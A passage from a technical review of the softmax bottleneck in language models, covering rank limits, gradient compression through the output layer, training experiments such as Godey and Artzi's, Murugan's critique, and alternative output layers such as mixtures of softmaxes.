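| king | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| woman | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| queen | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| man | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the even case, the cross-entropy is log 4 = 1.386 instead of log 2 = 0.693, and half of all samples would be words that don't fit. In the uneven case, "woman" is one-ninth as likely as either of the words that don't fit.

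Chang and McCallum generalise the example. Whenever the rows for a group of words lie in a small enough subspace, a single hidden state can't produce some multi-mode distributions over those words. In a multi-mode distribution, several words are likely but their rows are not close together. Chang and colleagues give the names that might follow "My favorite actor is Ryan" as another case in which several distinct words are likely.

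The strict limit of 0.25 needs an exact parallelogram, which a trained matrix with hundreds of dimensions is unlikely to contain. Let δ be the error in the parallelogram, w(king) + w(woman) − w(queen) − w(man). Then

log [p(king) p(woman) / (p(queen) p(man))] = δ·h

To give "king" and "woman" a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each, the model needs δ·h to be 2 log 49, or about 7.8. This is impossible only if δ = 0, when the parallelogram is exact. Any nonzero δ allows it if h is long enough in the direction of δ. The smaller δ is, the longer h must be, and a very long h may disturb the logits of thousands of other tokens.

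There is only modest evidence that this makes trained models much worse. Chang and colleagues continued training GPT-2 with different output layers and compared perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Chang and McCallum's replacement, which uses several hidden states for each prediction, lowered the smallest GPT-2's perplexity on web text from 18.96 to 18.68. It also gives the output layer states from earlier positions and layers. An ordinary softmax layer with the same extra input reached 18.74, so most of the gain did not require several hidden states per prediction. Chang and colleagues also report that the problem had not completely disappeared in the far larger GPT-3.5.

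### How many tokens can share the top

The results so far concern the limits of a given W. Other results concern what the best possible W could do with the same number of dimensions. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. With the circle of rows, a token's probability rises continuously from 1/v towards 1 as h grows from zero along that token's row. The probability of a most likely token always lies in this range, so some length of h gives the right one.

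The proof does not cover the other tokens, and the circle would fail on a real computer. With 100,000 tokens on a circle of radius 1, a top probability of 0.8 requires logits of about a billion, with a gap of only about 2 between the top token and its neighbours. Standard 32-bit numbers of that size are 64 apart, so the computer could not distinguish the top token from its neighbours. The result is still enough to support Godey and Artzi's argument that expressivity alone can't explain the bottleneck.

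Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, extend the question to k equally likely tokens. They prove that a suitable W can represent the uniform distribution on every possible set of k tokens if d is at least 2k, and that no smaller hidden size will do. (Since softmax never outputs zero, "represent" means coming as close as desired.)

The construction behind the first half is an old one from geometry, the cyclic polytope. Give each token a different number t and the row (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The components of h are then the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, and each token's logit is the value of this polynomial at its own t. The polynomial has no constant term, but a constant would only shift all logits equally. To single out k tokens with numbers s₁ to sₖ, choose the coefficients so that, apart from a constant, the logits are

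−γ (t − s₁)² (t − s₂)² … (t − sₖ)²

This is zero for the chosen tokens and negative for all others. As γ grows, the chosen tokens' total probability approaches one, split equally among them. Adding a polynomial of degree k − 1 to the logits can change the split to any other proportions. Four dimensions are therefore enough for any two words, such as "king" and "woman", to share the probability in any proportion, provided that W has this form rather than one that places word vectors in a parallelogram.

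The other half of the proof generalises the crossing diagonals. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. This means some weighted average of the first group's logits always equals a weighted average of the second group's, so the tokens in one group can't all outrank those in the other. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 members. With a hidden size of 4,096 and more than 4,097 tokens, every W therefore has some set of at most 2,049 tokens that can't all rank above the rest, whereas the best W can rank any set of 2,048 tokens above the rest.

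Polynomials of degree 4,096 are no more practical than logits of a billion, and a real network can't produce h exactly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also prove a version that tolerates errors in h. In that version, random rows represent the distributions with a small loss when the hidden size is proportional to k log(v/k). For ten tokens out of 100,000, the logarithm is about 9. The required size still grows roughly in proportion to the number of plausible tokens.

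Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, require correct probabilities only for the m most likely tokens. They prove that even a randomly initialised W can achieve this for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support this conclusion. They also derive limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify, but these limits apply to larger numbers of tokens and so are consistent with the title.

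The forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* outlines the proof for equal probabilities. The proof sets the m chosen logits to the same value, say 1, and uses the shortest h that produces them, which a formula gives directly. With a random W, the remaining logits are random numbers around zero, and the proof must show that none of them reaches 1. Multiplying h by a large number then makes the remaining tokens' probabilities negligible. According to the post, the proof uses some simplifying assumptions, but the method still works in experiments.

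If the entries of W are independent normal random numbers and m tokens are chosen, the logits of the other tokens have a standard deviation of about √(m/(d − m)). The largest of 100,000 such logits is usually less than 4.8 standard deviations from zero. For d = 4,096, the chosen tokens therefore have the highest logits in about nine cases out of ten when m is 170, and almost always when m is much smaller. If the rows of W are random with length 1, and h is 20 times the sum of the rows for "king" and "woman", each word gets a probability of about 0.4999.

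This is consistent with Chang and McCallum's result, which concerns matrices with a particular structure. In a random W, the rows for "queen" and "man" are unrelated to those for "king" and "woman", so raising the logits of one pair leaves those of the other near zero. Training creates relations between rows because a model that has learnt to predict "queen" in some context can then more easily predict related words there. The same relations make it harder to predict an unusual combination of words when a context calls for one. Grivas and colleagues' findings are compatible with Godey and Artzi's proof for a similar reason, since the tests used matrices produced by training, while the proof lets the modeller choose the matrix.

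Hidden sizes in the thousands therefore provide more than enough dimensions for ordinary contexts with a handful of likely words. Any serious difficulty there must come from how training arranges the rows or from the network's ability to find the right h. The top-m results don't show how well a model can do on the remaining tokens. If the top probabilities are right, the total probability of the remaining tokens is also right, but the model may divide it quite wrongly among tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

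### Finding the right hidden state

All these proofs assume that the network can produce whatever h the output layer needs. According to the Bloom filter post, a trained network probably couldn't use the formula for random matrices, because the formula requires inverting a different matrix for every set of tokens. The post describes another mechanism that a network might learn more easily.

In that mechanism, each token has a small random subset of the d dimensions as its code. The network adds up the codes of the k target tokens, the ones that should be likely, and a simple nonlinear layer turns the sum into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every dimension used by at least one of them. A token's logit is the number of its own dimensions that have a one. The target tokens always get the full count, and any other token gets it only if the target tokens' codes together cover all of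 its own. Computer scientists use the same scheme, known as a Bloom filter, to check quickly whether an item belongs to a set.

False alarms can be very rare. With 768 dimensions in total, 27 dimensions per code and 20 wanted tokens, the codes of the wanted tokens together cover about half of the dimensions. An unwanted token then has about a one in 70 million chance of getting the full count, so the chance of any false alarm among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is below one in a thousand. If one occurs, the extra token gets the same probability as each wanted token.

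In the post, a one-layer network trained on this task learnt weights that closely resembled such codes. In the rare cases where it failed, the codes of the right tokens covered the code of a wrong one. The network was tiny and its task artificial, and according to the post there is no evidence of Bloom filters in large language models. The experiment still shows that gradient descent can find hidden states for many different sets of tokens without inverting a matrix.

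Zucchet and colleagues study a less favourable case, in which the hidden states are random and fixed and only W can adapt. One simple way to set W is to sum, over the n contexts, the product of each context's desired logits with its hidden state. Multiplying W by one context's hidden state then gives that context's desired logits plus interference from the others. The interference has a variance of about nk/(dv), so the scheme works until n is roughly proportional to dv/k. Doubling the number of plausible tokens per context therefore halves the number of contexts that W can store. An upper bound in the same paper shows that no other way of setting W improves this dependence on k by more than logarithmic factors. Real networks also adapt their hidden states, so they are somewhere between this case and the ideal one.

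Contexts with many plausible tokens also take longer to learn, even when d is large enough for the model to represent the distribution exactly. In Zucchet and colleagues' analysis of a single context with k plausible tokens, the gap between the logits of plausible and implausible tokens at first grows at a rate of 1/k, because each plausible token appears in one out of k examples.

### Entangled tokens

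The shared hidden state also connects tokens that have no obvious relation in meaning. If the network changes h to raise one token's logit, the logits of all other tokens whose rows are not perpendicular to the change also change. The shortest change that raises token a's logit by 1 changes token b's logit by (wₐ·w_b)/(wₐ·wₐ). Tokens whose logits change together are called entangled. Some entanglement is unavoidable when v is much larger than d, because at most d nonzero rows can be perpendicular to one another.

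In 2025, researchers proposed that this entanglement helps to explain subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. On this account, a trait that makes one token more likely also makes the tokens entangled with it more likely, so they appear more often in the data. A second model trained on the data learns to make those tokens more likely, which makes the original token more likely too. One objection is that the proposal's supporters did not test the entanglement directly. Two tokens may become more likely together because earlier layers respond to both, in which case the output layer need not be the cause.

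The bottleneck also forces little entanglement on a typical pair of tokens. For v rows of length 1, the average squared dot product between different rows is at least (v − d)/(d(v − 1)), which is known as the Welch bound. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the typical dot product must therefore be at least about 0.015 in size. At that size, raising one token's logit by 5 would change another's by less than 0.1, often downwards. Random rows come very close to this minimum. A shortage of dimensions alone therefore doesn't require a strong link between a particular word and a particular number. Such a link would have to come from the way training arranged W, or from the layers before it. Small effects could still add up over many tokens and training examples, so the estimate doesn't refute the proposal. A direct test would change the dot products between the relevant rows, leave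 the rest of the model alone, and check whether the trait is still passed on.

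## Training experiments that narrow the output layer

Proofs about the best possible W don't show what happens when a model learns W together with all the layers before it. Small models are a natural place to study this because they have small hidden sizes but full-sized vocabularies.

### Small models that get worse late in training

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) examined Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Pythia's developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training, so anyone can follow how performance changed. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on text from the training collection fell and then rose again late in training, an effect Godey and colleagues call saturation.

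The 160-million-parameter model got worse on other tests too. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 at the best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end of training. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, dropped from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent. Godey and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of text, to the larger models. The small models' final checkpoints did about 8 per cent worse than the formula predicted, and their best checkpoints about 4 per cent worse.

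A limit on expressivity can't explain this decline by itself. The rank limit is the same throughout training, so the earlier, better weights were still possible. Reaching that limit should stop a model from improving, not make it worse. The decline must come from how training changed the weights, although a narrow output layer may have made those changes less stable.

Two internal changes roughly coincided with the decline. One was in the singular values of W. In the small models, these values became more equal during training until they were nearly uniform, and then the largest abruptly came to dominate the others. The larger models' singular values were more stable and showed no clear trend.

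The hidden states at the last layer also began to point in similar directions. Godey and colleagues measured this with the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Pythia suite, only the models with 160 million parameters or fewer had a high average similarity at the last layer, and it rose sharply at about the time their performance fell. The 410-million-parameter model fits the pattern less well, since its loss also rose even though its similarity was not high.

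This crowding is a form of representation degeneration. Jun Gao and colleagues described the problem in 2019 for output embeddings, the rows of W, which tend to gather in a narrow cone when a model trains on a large dataset. The form of the gradient suggests why. For token i, the gradient of the loss with respect to its row is

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. A rare token is almost never the next one, so nearly every training step pushes its row slightly away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share a common direction, the rows of all rare tokens drift the opposite way together.

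A cone is not harmful in itself. Adding the same vector to every row of W can bring the rows' cosine similarity as close to 1 as desired without changing any probabilities. A component c shared by all hidden states adds the same vector Wc to the logits in every context, which works like a bias and is a convenient way to make common tokens likely everywhere. If this shared component is three times as long as the part that varies between contexts, the average cosine similarity is about 0.9, but the varying part is as informative as before. Godey and colleagues suspect that the dominant directions after the collapse reflect token frequency, so the crowding may be a symptom of saturation rather than its cause.

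The evidence is also a correlation, and it comes from a single suite because no other suite had released enough checkpoints of small models. The last layer is strongly crowded in the smallest GPT-2 but not in OPT-125M, a Meta model of about the same size. Godey and colleagues could not tell whether the GPT-2 model had saturated. They therefore don't claim that all small models saturate.

### Restricted heads on frozen models

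To vary the rank directly, Godey and colleagues took trained models, froze everything before the output layer and trained a new output layer of the form W = AB, where A is v × r and B is r × d, so W has rank at most r. They trained each new output layer on about 150 million tokens, with a learning rate chosen for the layer's size. Perplexity worsened noticeably once r fell below about 1,000, both in small Pythia models and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

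Because the network was frozen, training the head could not change the hidden states. The damage must therefore come from the narrow head itself, not from poor training signals reaching the earlier layers. The experiment may exaggerate the damage, however, because the network had learned its hidden states with a wider head. A network trained with a narrow head from the start could adapt its hidden states to it.

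Godey and colleagues conclude from this result that the head is probably not a major limit for models with hidden sizes in the thousands. They also found that the loss of Pythia-1B rose only slowly as its head became narrower. Performance began to suffer when the error of the best approximation to the original head at that rank exceeded about 60 per cent of the head's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). As with the repeating language, an approximation with a large squared error can still predict well.

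Godey and colleagues also tried to estimate the dimensionality of language without a neural network. They counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens and put the resulting distributions into a matrix. Halving the approximation error took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

These numbers are not required hidden sizes, because they come from a matrix of probabilities rather than log probabilities, and the rank of a probability matrix is a poor guide to how many dimensions a softmax layer needs. For example, in the language where every text repeats a single token, the probability matrix has rank v, but a softmax layer can approximate it arbitrarily closely with only two dimensions. Sequences that occur only once in the data add the same kind of row, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

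### What reaches the hidden state

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does much of its damage during training, whatever distributions it can express. Training relies on backpropagation, which works out how the loss depends on each weight by starting at the output and moving back through the layers. The first result is the gradient with respect to the logits, whose component for token i is pᵢ − yᵢ. It has v components. The next step multiplies it by W:

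∂loss/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y) = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ − wₜ

where wᵢ is the row of token i and t is the token that came next. All earlier layers learn from these d numbers alone. If two logit gradients differ only by a vector perpendicular to every column of W, they have the same effect on h.

In the three-token model of the first section, almost all of the gradient can be lost as it passes back through the output layer. The weights are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and at h = 1 the probabilities are 0.340, 0.399 and 0.262. If token 1 comes next, the logit gradient is (−0.660, 0.399, 0.262), a strong signal to raise token 1's logit and lower the others. Multiplying each component by its token's weight and adding the results gives the gradient with respect to h, which is only −0.004. If token 2 comes next instead, that gradient is −0.164.

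The tiny gradient for token 1 is correct. No value of h can raise token 1's probability much above 0.340, and at h = 1 the probability is already close to its maximum, so changing h would barely help. Training can still change W, whose gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by h. Since h = 1, that gradient is (−0.660, 0.399, 0.262), and the next training step raises token 1's weight and lowers the other two.

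Godey and Artzi also prove a limit that covers all contexts at once. With one context per row, the logits form the matrix HWᵀ. If a training step changes H by ΔH and W by ΔW, the logits change by

(H + ΔH)(W + ΔW)ᵀ − HWᵀ = ΔH(W + ΔW)ᵀ + HΔWᵀ

Each term on the right has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d. The gradient with respect to the logits usually has a much higher rank. If a context has only one observed continuation, its row of p − y is negative at the observed token and positive everywhere else. Suppose m different tokens, fewer than v, are each the only observed continuation of some context. The rows for these contexts and the columns for these tokens form an m-by-m matrix. In each row of this matrix, the negative entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the other entries, so the matrix has rank m and the gradient has rank at least m. In the Pythia models,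 the measured rank of the logit gradient approached v as the batch (the set of texts used for one training step) grew.

No single step can therefore follow the logit gradient exactly. But this limit on updates follows from the old limit on outputs, because the difference between any two matrices of rank d has rank at most 2d, whichever method produced them. A step along the full logit gradient would usually lead to logits that no model with that hidden size can produce.

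### How much of the gradient is lost

To measure the compression, Godey and Artzi split the logit gradient into a part that affects h and a perpendicular part that does not. They used 10,000 web documents and models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The norm of the perpendicular part was about 95 to 99 per cent of the norm of the whole gradient. In OLMo 2 1B, this ratio was nearly constant throughout training.

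The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the lost part has 0.99 of the gradient's length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14, and if the lost part has 0.95, the surviving part has 0.31. This agrees with the cosine similarity between the gradient and its surviving part, which Godey and Artzi put mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Murugan's critical reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), misreads a loss of 95 to 99 per cent of the norm as meaning that only 1 to 5 per cent survives.

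A random subspace would preserve about as much of a vector's length. On average, each of v perpendicular directions holds 1/v of the vector's squared length, so a random d-dimensional subspace holds d/v of it. The projected vector therefore has about √(d/v) of the original length.

| Model | d | v | Surviving length | Lost length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 50,257 | 0.12 | 0.992 |
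| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.18 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 0.25 | 0.968 |

These losses follow from the matrix sizes alone and fall inside or just above the measured range. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by Godey and Artzi, reports that trained heads lose about as much as random matrices of the same shape. In its 135-million-parameter model, the loss was over 99 per cent.

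Godey and Artzi regard this as a missed opportunity, because the gradient is concentrated in relatively few directions. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture 70 per cent of it, although capturing 99.9 per cent took up to 30,000. But the model also uses W to make predictions, and the directions with the largest gradients may not be the most useful for that. No W can preserve the signal for every token. If a gradient has only one nonzero component, any W of rank d preserves exactly d/v of its squared length, averaged evenly over all tokens, so keeping more of the signal for common tokens means keeping less for rare ones.

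The gradient can lose length without losing information about the next token. Anyone who knows W and h can compute Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, subtract the gradient at h from it, and obtain wₜ, the row of W for the token that came next. This identifies the token as long as all rows are different. The reduction from v components to d discards only logit changes that h could not produce, since h cannot change every logit separately. For a given W, the gradient at h is exact, and a small step against it lowers the loss more than an equally long step in any other direction.

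Moving h also affects other tokens. Godey and Artzi traced the signal through GPT-2's output matrix for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The correct token always received the strongest push, but the signal for "May" also favoured other months, "Might" and "Mayhem". The signal for "1907" also favoured neighbouring years and fragments with no apparent connection to it, such as "metry". These are the entangled tokens described in the previous section. Raising other months may well help in similar sentences about dates, but raising "Might" probably doesn't.

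Another comparison exaggerates the problem with the output layer. On batches of 1,024 tokens, Godey and Artzi changed the logits directly along their gradient, and then by the same amount in the direction that results from moving the hidden states. The direct change lowered the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently, though the difference shrank as the hidden size grew. But the direct change only adjusts each position's logits in favour of the token observed there. It would teach the model nothing about other text, and usually no change to the weights could produce it. Testing whether the compression matters in practice requires training models.

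### Eight models with different head ranks

For their main training experiment, Godey and Artzi built eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each with six transformer layers and a hidden size of 4,096. The models differed only in the output layer, which was again a product of two thin matrices, with a rank between 32 and 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text, with a vocabulary of 49,152.

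The model with rank 4,096 needed about 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32, a 16-fold difference in speed. The table gives results at the end of training. The third column is the plain average of six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and the last column is the length that a random subspace of that rank would preserve.

| Head rank | LAMBADA perplexity | Average score | √(rank/v) |
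|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 42.0 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 129.7 | 45.2 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 73.2 | 46.3 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 50.4 | 0.14 |
| 2,048 | 37.6 | 50.5 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 50.8 | 0.29 |

The 16-fold difference comes from a head far narrower than those of ordinary language models. Most of the improvement occurs below rank 1,024, which agrees well with the threshold in the frozen-model experiment. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 changes the average benchmark score little. Godey and Artzi report a gain of 0.55 points using a weighted average, but the gain in the plain average is 0.26, and the SciQ score falls from 73.8 to 71.3. However, the validation losses of all eight models, on text held out from training, remained clearly separated.

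Performance doesn't closely track the surviving length either. Increasing the rank from 32 to 64 would raise that length by only 0.01, yet perplexity falls by two-thirds. Increasing the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 would raise the length by 0.09, but perplexity barely changes.

In *Gradient Bottleneck*, the description that accompanies the released models, Godey and Artzi attribute any difference in performance to the gradient bottleneck alone. The experiment does not support this, because a lower rank restricts both the outputs and the gradients, and these runs can't show how much each contributes. The eight transformers are equally expressive, but the complete models are not, since a head of rank 32 confines a model's outputs to 32 dimensions. Zucchet and colleagues' result implies that even the best such head could place every possible set of 16 tokens above all others, but not every set of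 17. Performance also worsened below rank 1,000 in the frozen-model experiment, where no gradient reached the transformer. In addition, all eight models used the same learning rate, which may not have suited every rank equally well.

### SpamLang

To rule out limited expressivity as a factor, Godey and Artzi trained on SpamLang, a language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. In theory, two dimensions are enough to represent this language. With a hidden size of 576, even random rows for W would work comfortably, without the enormous logits that the two-dimensional construction needs.

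They trained a transformer of that width, with 106 million parameters besides its embeddings, on 41 million tokens. The vocabulary ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, the model learnt the language at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew, it learnt more slowly and became more sensitive to the learning rate, until it failed to converge properly at any rate they tried. In sample outputs, the model with 16,384 symbols kept repeating its starting symbol, while the one with 131,072 soon switched to others.

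This looks like a failure of training and not of expressivity, since suitable weights exist. Gradient compression may not be the cause, because a larger vocabulary also leaves fewer texts for each symbol, as Murugan points out. Training used 5,000 batches of 128 texts, or 640,000 in all. Each symbol appears in about 625 texts when there are 1,024 symbols, but in about five on average when there are 131,072, and roughly 1,000 of those never appear. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences per symbol, but most of these are copies within the same few 64-token texts.

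Murugan tested the effect of such copies in a simple network that had to learn a fixed but shuffled pairing of symbols. Texts of 1 token and of 64 tokens gave the same loss when each symbol appeared in four texts, so the copies had contributed nothing. In another test, both text lengths had 128 token positions per symbol:

| Text length | Texts per symbol | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.03 | 100% |
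| 64 | 2 | 6.12 | 26.6% |

The number of separate texts clearly matters in this task. But the network had no attention layers, so the copies produced identical gradients by design. A model also has to learn a shuffled pairing symbol by symbol, whereas in SpamLang it can learn a general rule, to repeat the previous symbol.

Godey and Artzi repeated the experiment with tied embeddings, where the model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. A tied model could predict the next symbol by passing the input vector through the network unchanged, even for a symbol that never occurred in training. The tied models still had about as much difficulty as the others. A shortage of texts therefore does not seem to fully explain why the network failed to find this rule, although the result does not show that gradient compression was the obstacle.

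SpamLang therefore separates expressivity from training fairly well, but it doesn't separate gradient compression from other training difficulties. It would help to increase the number of texts in proportion to the vocabulary, so that each symbol appears equally often at every vocabulary size. It would also help to change the hidden size while keeping the vocabulary and the number of texts fixed.

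Godey and Artzi repeated the test in *Copy-Paste Language Models* with vocabularies of up to about 512,000 symbols. At the largest size, an ordinary model reached 34 per cent accuracy. A model with an additional output path that can copy an earlier token solved the task at every size. Godey and Artzi interpret this as evidence for the gradient bottleneck, because the copying path compresses gradients much less. But in SpamLang, copying from any earlier position gives the right answer, so the copying path has to learn only one rule, rather than learn each symbol separately. Both explanations would therefore predict its success.

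### Restricting only the gradient

Murugan also ran the comparison that the 2B experiment lacked. One set of models had a low-rank output layer, as in Godey and Artzi's runs. Another set used a full-rank W and updated it normally, but sent a lower-rank gradient back to the hidden state. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its usual overall size so that only its directions changed. The table gives the increase in loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

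| Model | Rank kept | Gradient restricted | Whole output layer restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient harmed training, which supports part of Godey and Artzi's case. Restricting the whole output layer did more harm in every comparison, so using a low-rank head to measure the gradient's effect overestimates it. Restricting the gradient alone caused about a third to two-thirds of the harm caused by restricting the whole layer. The figure for the larger model is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero if the run used to choose the learning rates is left out.

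The experiment removes directions along which h could have moved, whereas an ordinary model's hidden state already receives the complete gradient for its d components. Murugan concludes that the harm from removing useful directions doesn't show that the perpendicular part of the logit gradient would help if it reached the earlier layers. That part already helps train W. When Murugan removed it from the updates to W and left the gradient at h unchanged, the byte model's loss rose by 0.63, more than in any of the comparisons above.

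Another of Murugan's controls is less convincing. The experiment gave a byte-level model up to 3,840 extra output classes that were never correct. This made v up to 16 times as large relative to d but barely changed the loss. A model soon learns to give such classes almost no probability, so their components of the logit gradient nearly vanish and the larger vocabulary adds little gradient to compress.

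The small scale of these experiments is a serious limitation. Murugan's largest model has 2.26 million parameters, and the main runs used 1.23 million tokens, compared with 2 billion parameters and 11 billion tokens in Godey and Artzi's experiments. The proportions might be quite different in large models.

### Attempts to restore the missing signal

If the lost part of the gradient is valuable, supplying more of it should speed up training. Godey and Artzi tried three modifications that kept the ordinary output layer. They encouraged the columns of W to be perpendicular, added a penalty when the change in the logits diverged from the full logit gradient, and used feedback alignment, which replaces W with a random matrix when sending the error backwards. All three slowed training. They conclude that the problem needs a new output layer.

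Murugan also tried random and adaptive return matrices, extra routes into earlier layers, and additional prediction losses at intermediate layers. Some of these helped when the learning rate was badly chosen, but none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation after tuning. A learnt route gave a small improvement over a single step, but raising the ordinary learning rate by 10 per cent gave a larger one. These failures are not very surprising, since the ordinary gradient is already the best direction for a small change in h. Some other signal could still help over a longer run.

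*Copy-Paste Language Models* offers the most favourable evidence for a second route. Its copying path lowered the loss of a 135-million-parameter model from 2.794 to 2.763. When Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from this path into the rest of the network, about a quarter of the improvement remained, so most of the benefit came from training the network through the copying path. This doesn't necessarily mean the benefit came from avoiding compression, because copying also needs hidden states that make earlier tokens easy to find, and the network is less likely to develop them without that gradient.

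In a further test, Godey and Artzi trained byte-level models, which have 257 outputs and 576 hidden dimensions. The copying path did not improve these models, even though they used it about as much. The gradient bottleneck predicts this result, since W loses no part of the logit gradient when it has full rank. But full rank also removes the limit on expressible distributions, and bytes are easier to predict than tokens from a large vocabulary, so either difference could also explain the result. Both tests used a single run per model.

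Murugan proposes a stricter standard for such evidence. A successful method would leave the model's predictions unchanged, deliver the missing signal by another route, and reliably beat well-tuned backpropagation across tasks and model sizes. The copying path doesn't meet this standard because it changes the output distribution as well as the gradient.

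## Comparisons with other output layers

Since 2017, researchers have proposed several replacements for the single softmax layer. Many of them predict text better, but it is less clear that they do so by relieving the bottleneck.

### Averaging after the softmax

The best-known replacement is the mixture of softmaxes proposed by Yang and colleagues. For each context, the network computes K hidden states h₁ to h_K instead of one, along with K weights π₁ to π_K that sum to one. All the hidden states use the same W, and the output is a weighted average of the resulting distributions:

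p = π₁ softmax(Wh₁) + … + π_K softmax(Wh_K)

The rank theorem relies on every log-probability being a logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens in a given context. An average of softmax distributions generally does not have this form, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

The three-token model of the first section shows the difference. It could not produce the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) with any single h. An equal mixture of its outputs at h = 7.2 and h = −5.8 produces it almost exactly:

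| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 7.2 | 0.232 | 0.733 | 0.036 |
| h = −5.8 | 0.169 | 0.067 | 0.764 |
| Average of the two | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

All outputs of the original model satisfy 13 log p₂ + 8 log p₃ = 21 log p₁. For the average of the two distributions, the left side is −19.2 and the right side is −33.8, so the mixture is not on the curve. Averaging the two hidden states instead gives h = 0.7 and the distribution (0.339, 0.379, 0.282), which is on the curve.

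A mixture can also give most of its probability to "king" and "woman", even if the four rows form an exact parallelogram. One component can give nearly all its probability to "king" and another to "woman".

A mixture of softmaxes still can't make an unargmaxable token the single most probable one if all components share W. In every component of the toy model, p₁ is a weighted geometric mean of p₂ and p₃, so it is at most (13/21)p₂ + (8/21)p₃. Averaging the components preserves this inequality, so token 1 is never strictly more probable than both of the others. The same argument applies to any token whose row of W lies in the convex hull of the other rows.

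### The results of 2017

Yang and colleagues added mixtures of 15 softmaxes to AWD-LSTM, a strong recurrent language model of the time, while keeping the number of parameters about the same. Test perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.44 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, and from 65.8 to 61.45 on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. On a much larger collection of about a billion words, a mixture of seven softmaxes lowered the perplexity of a simpler recurrent model from 42.77 to 37.10. The mixture also fitted the training text of this larger collection better, so its advantage there did not come from less overfitting.

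As a control, Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states before a single softmax, using the same number of parameters as the best mixture. Before the final fine-tuning, the control's perplexity was 57.55 on Penn Treebank and 65.98 on WikiText-2, compared with 55.97 and 63.33 for the mixture. The mixture's gain therefore came at least partly from averaging after the softmax, and not from the extra parameters alone.

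They also looked for contexts in which the mixture did much better than the control. In one, an article on international politics continues "as the days go by the south". The mixture's most likely next words included "africa", "african", "korea" and "korean", whereas the control's top prediction was the end of the sentence. Because these examples were chosen for the mixture's success, they illustrate the improvement but don't measure it.

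The mixture has to compute K distributions over the whole vocabulary, so training took two to three times as long in most settings, and 6.4 times as long on WikiText-2 when each model used its best settings on one GPU.

Zhilin Yang and others designed Mixtape in 2019 to avoid most of this cost. It mixes logits instead of probabilities, but gives each token its own weights:

pᵢ ∝ exp(Σₖ πₖᵢ hₖ·wᵢ)

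Because the weights vary by token, the sum generally does not reduce to the logit of one averaged hidden state, as it would if every token had the same weights, and the rank limit no longer applies. The model also needs only one softmax over the vocabulary.

### Reshaping the logits

Another approach keeps a single hidden state and passes each logit through a nonlinear function. Kanai and colleagues proposed sigsoftmax, which multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)):

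pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) σ(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) σ(ℓⱼ)

This is an ordinary softmax applied to 2ℓ − log(1 + exp(ℓ)). The slope of this function is close to 2 for very negative logits and close to 1 for large positive ones, so it stretches the differences between low logits. Unlike with a plain softmax, adding a constant to all logits changes the distribution, somewhat like changing the temperature.

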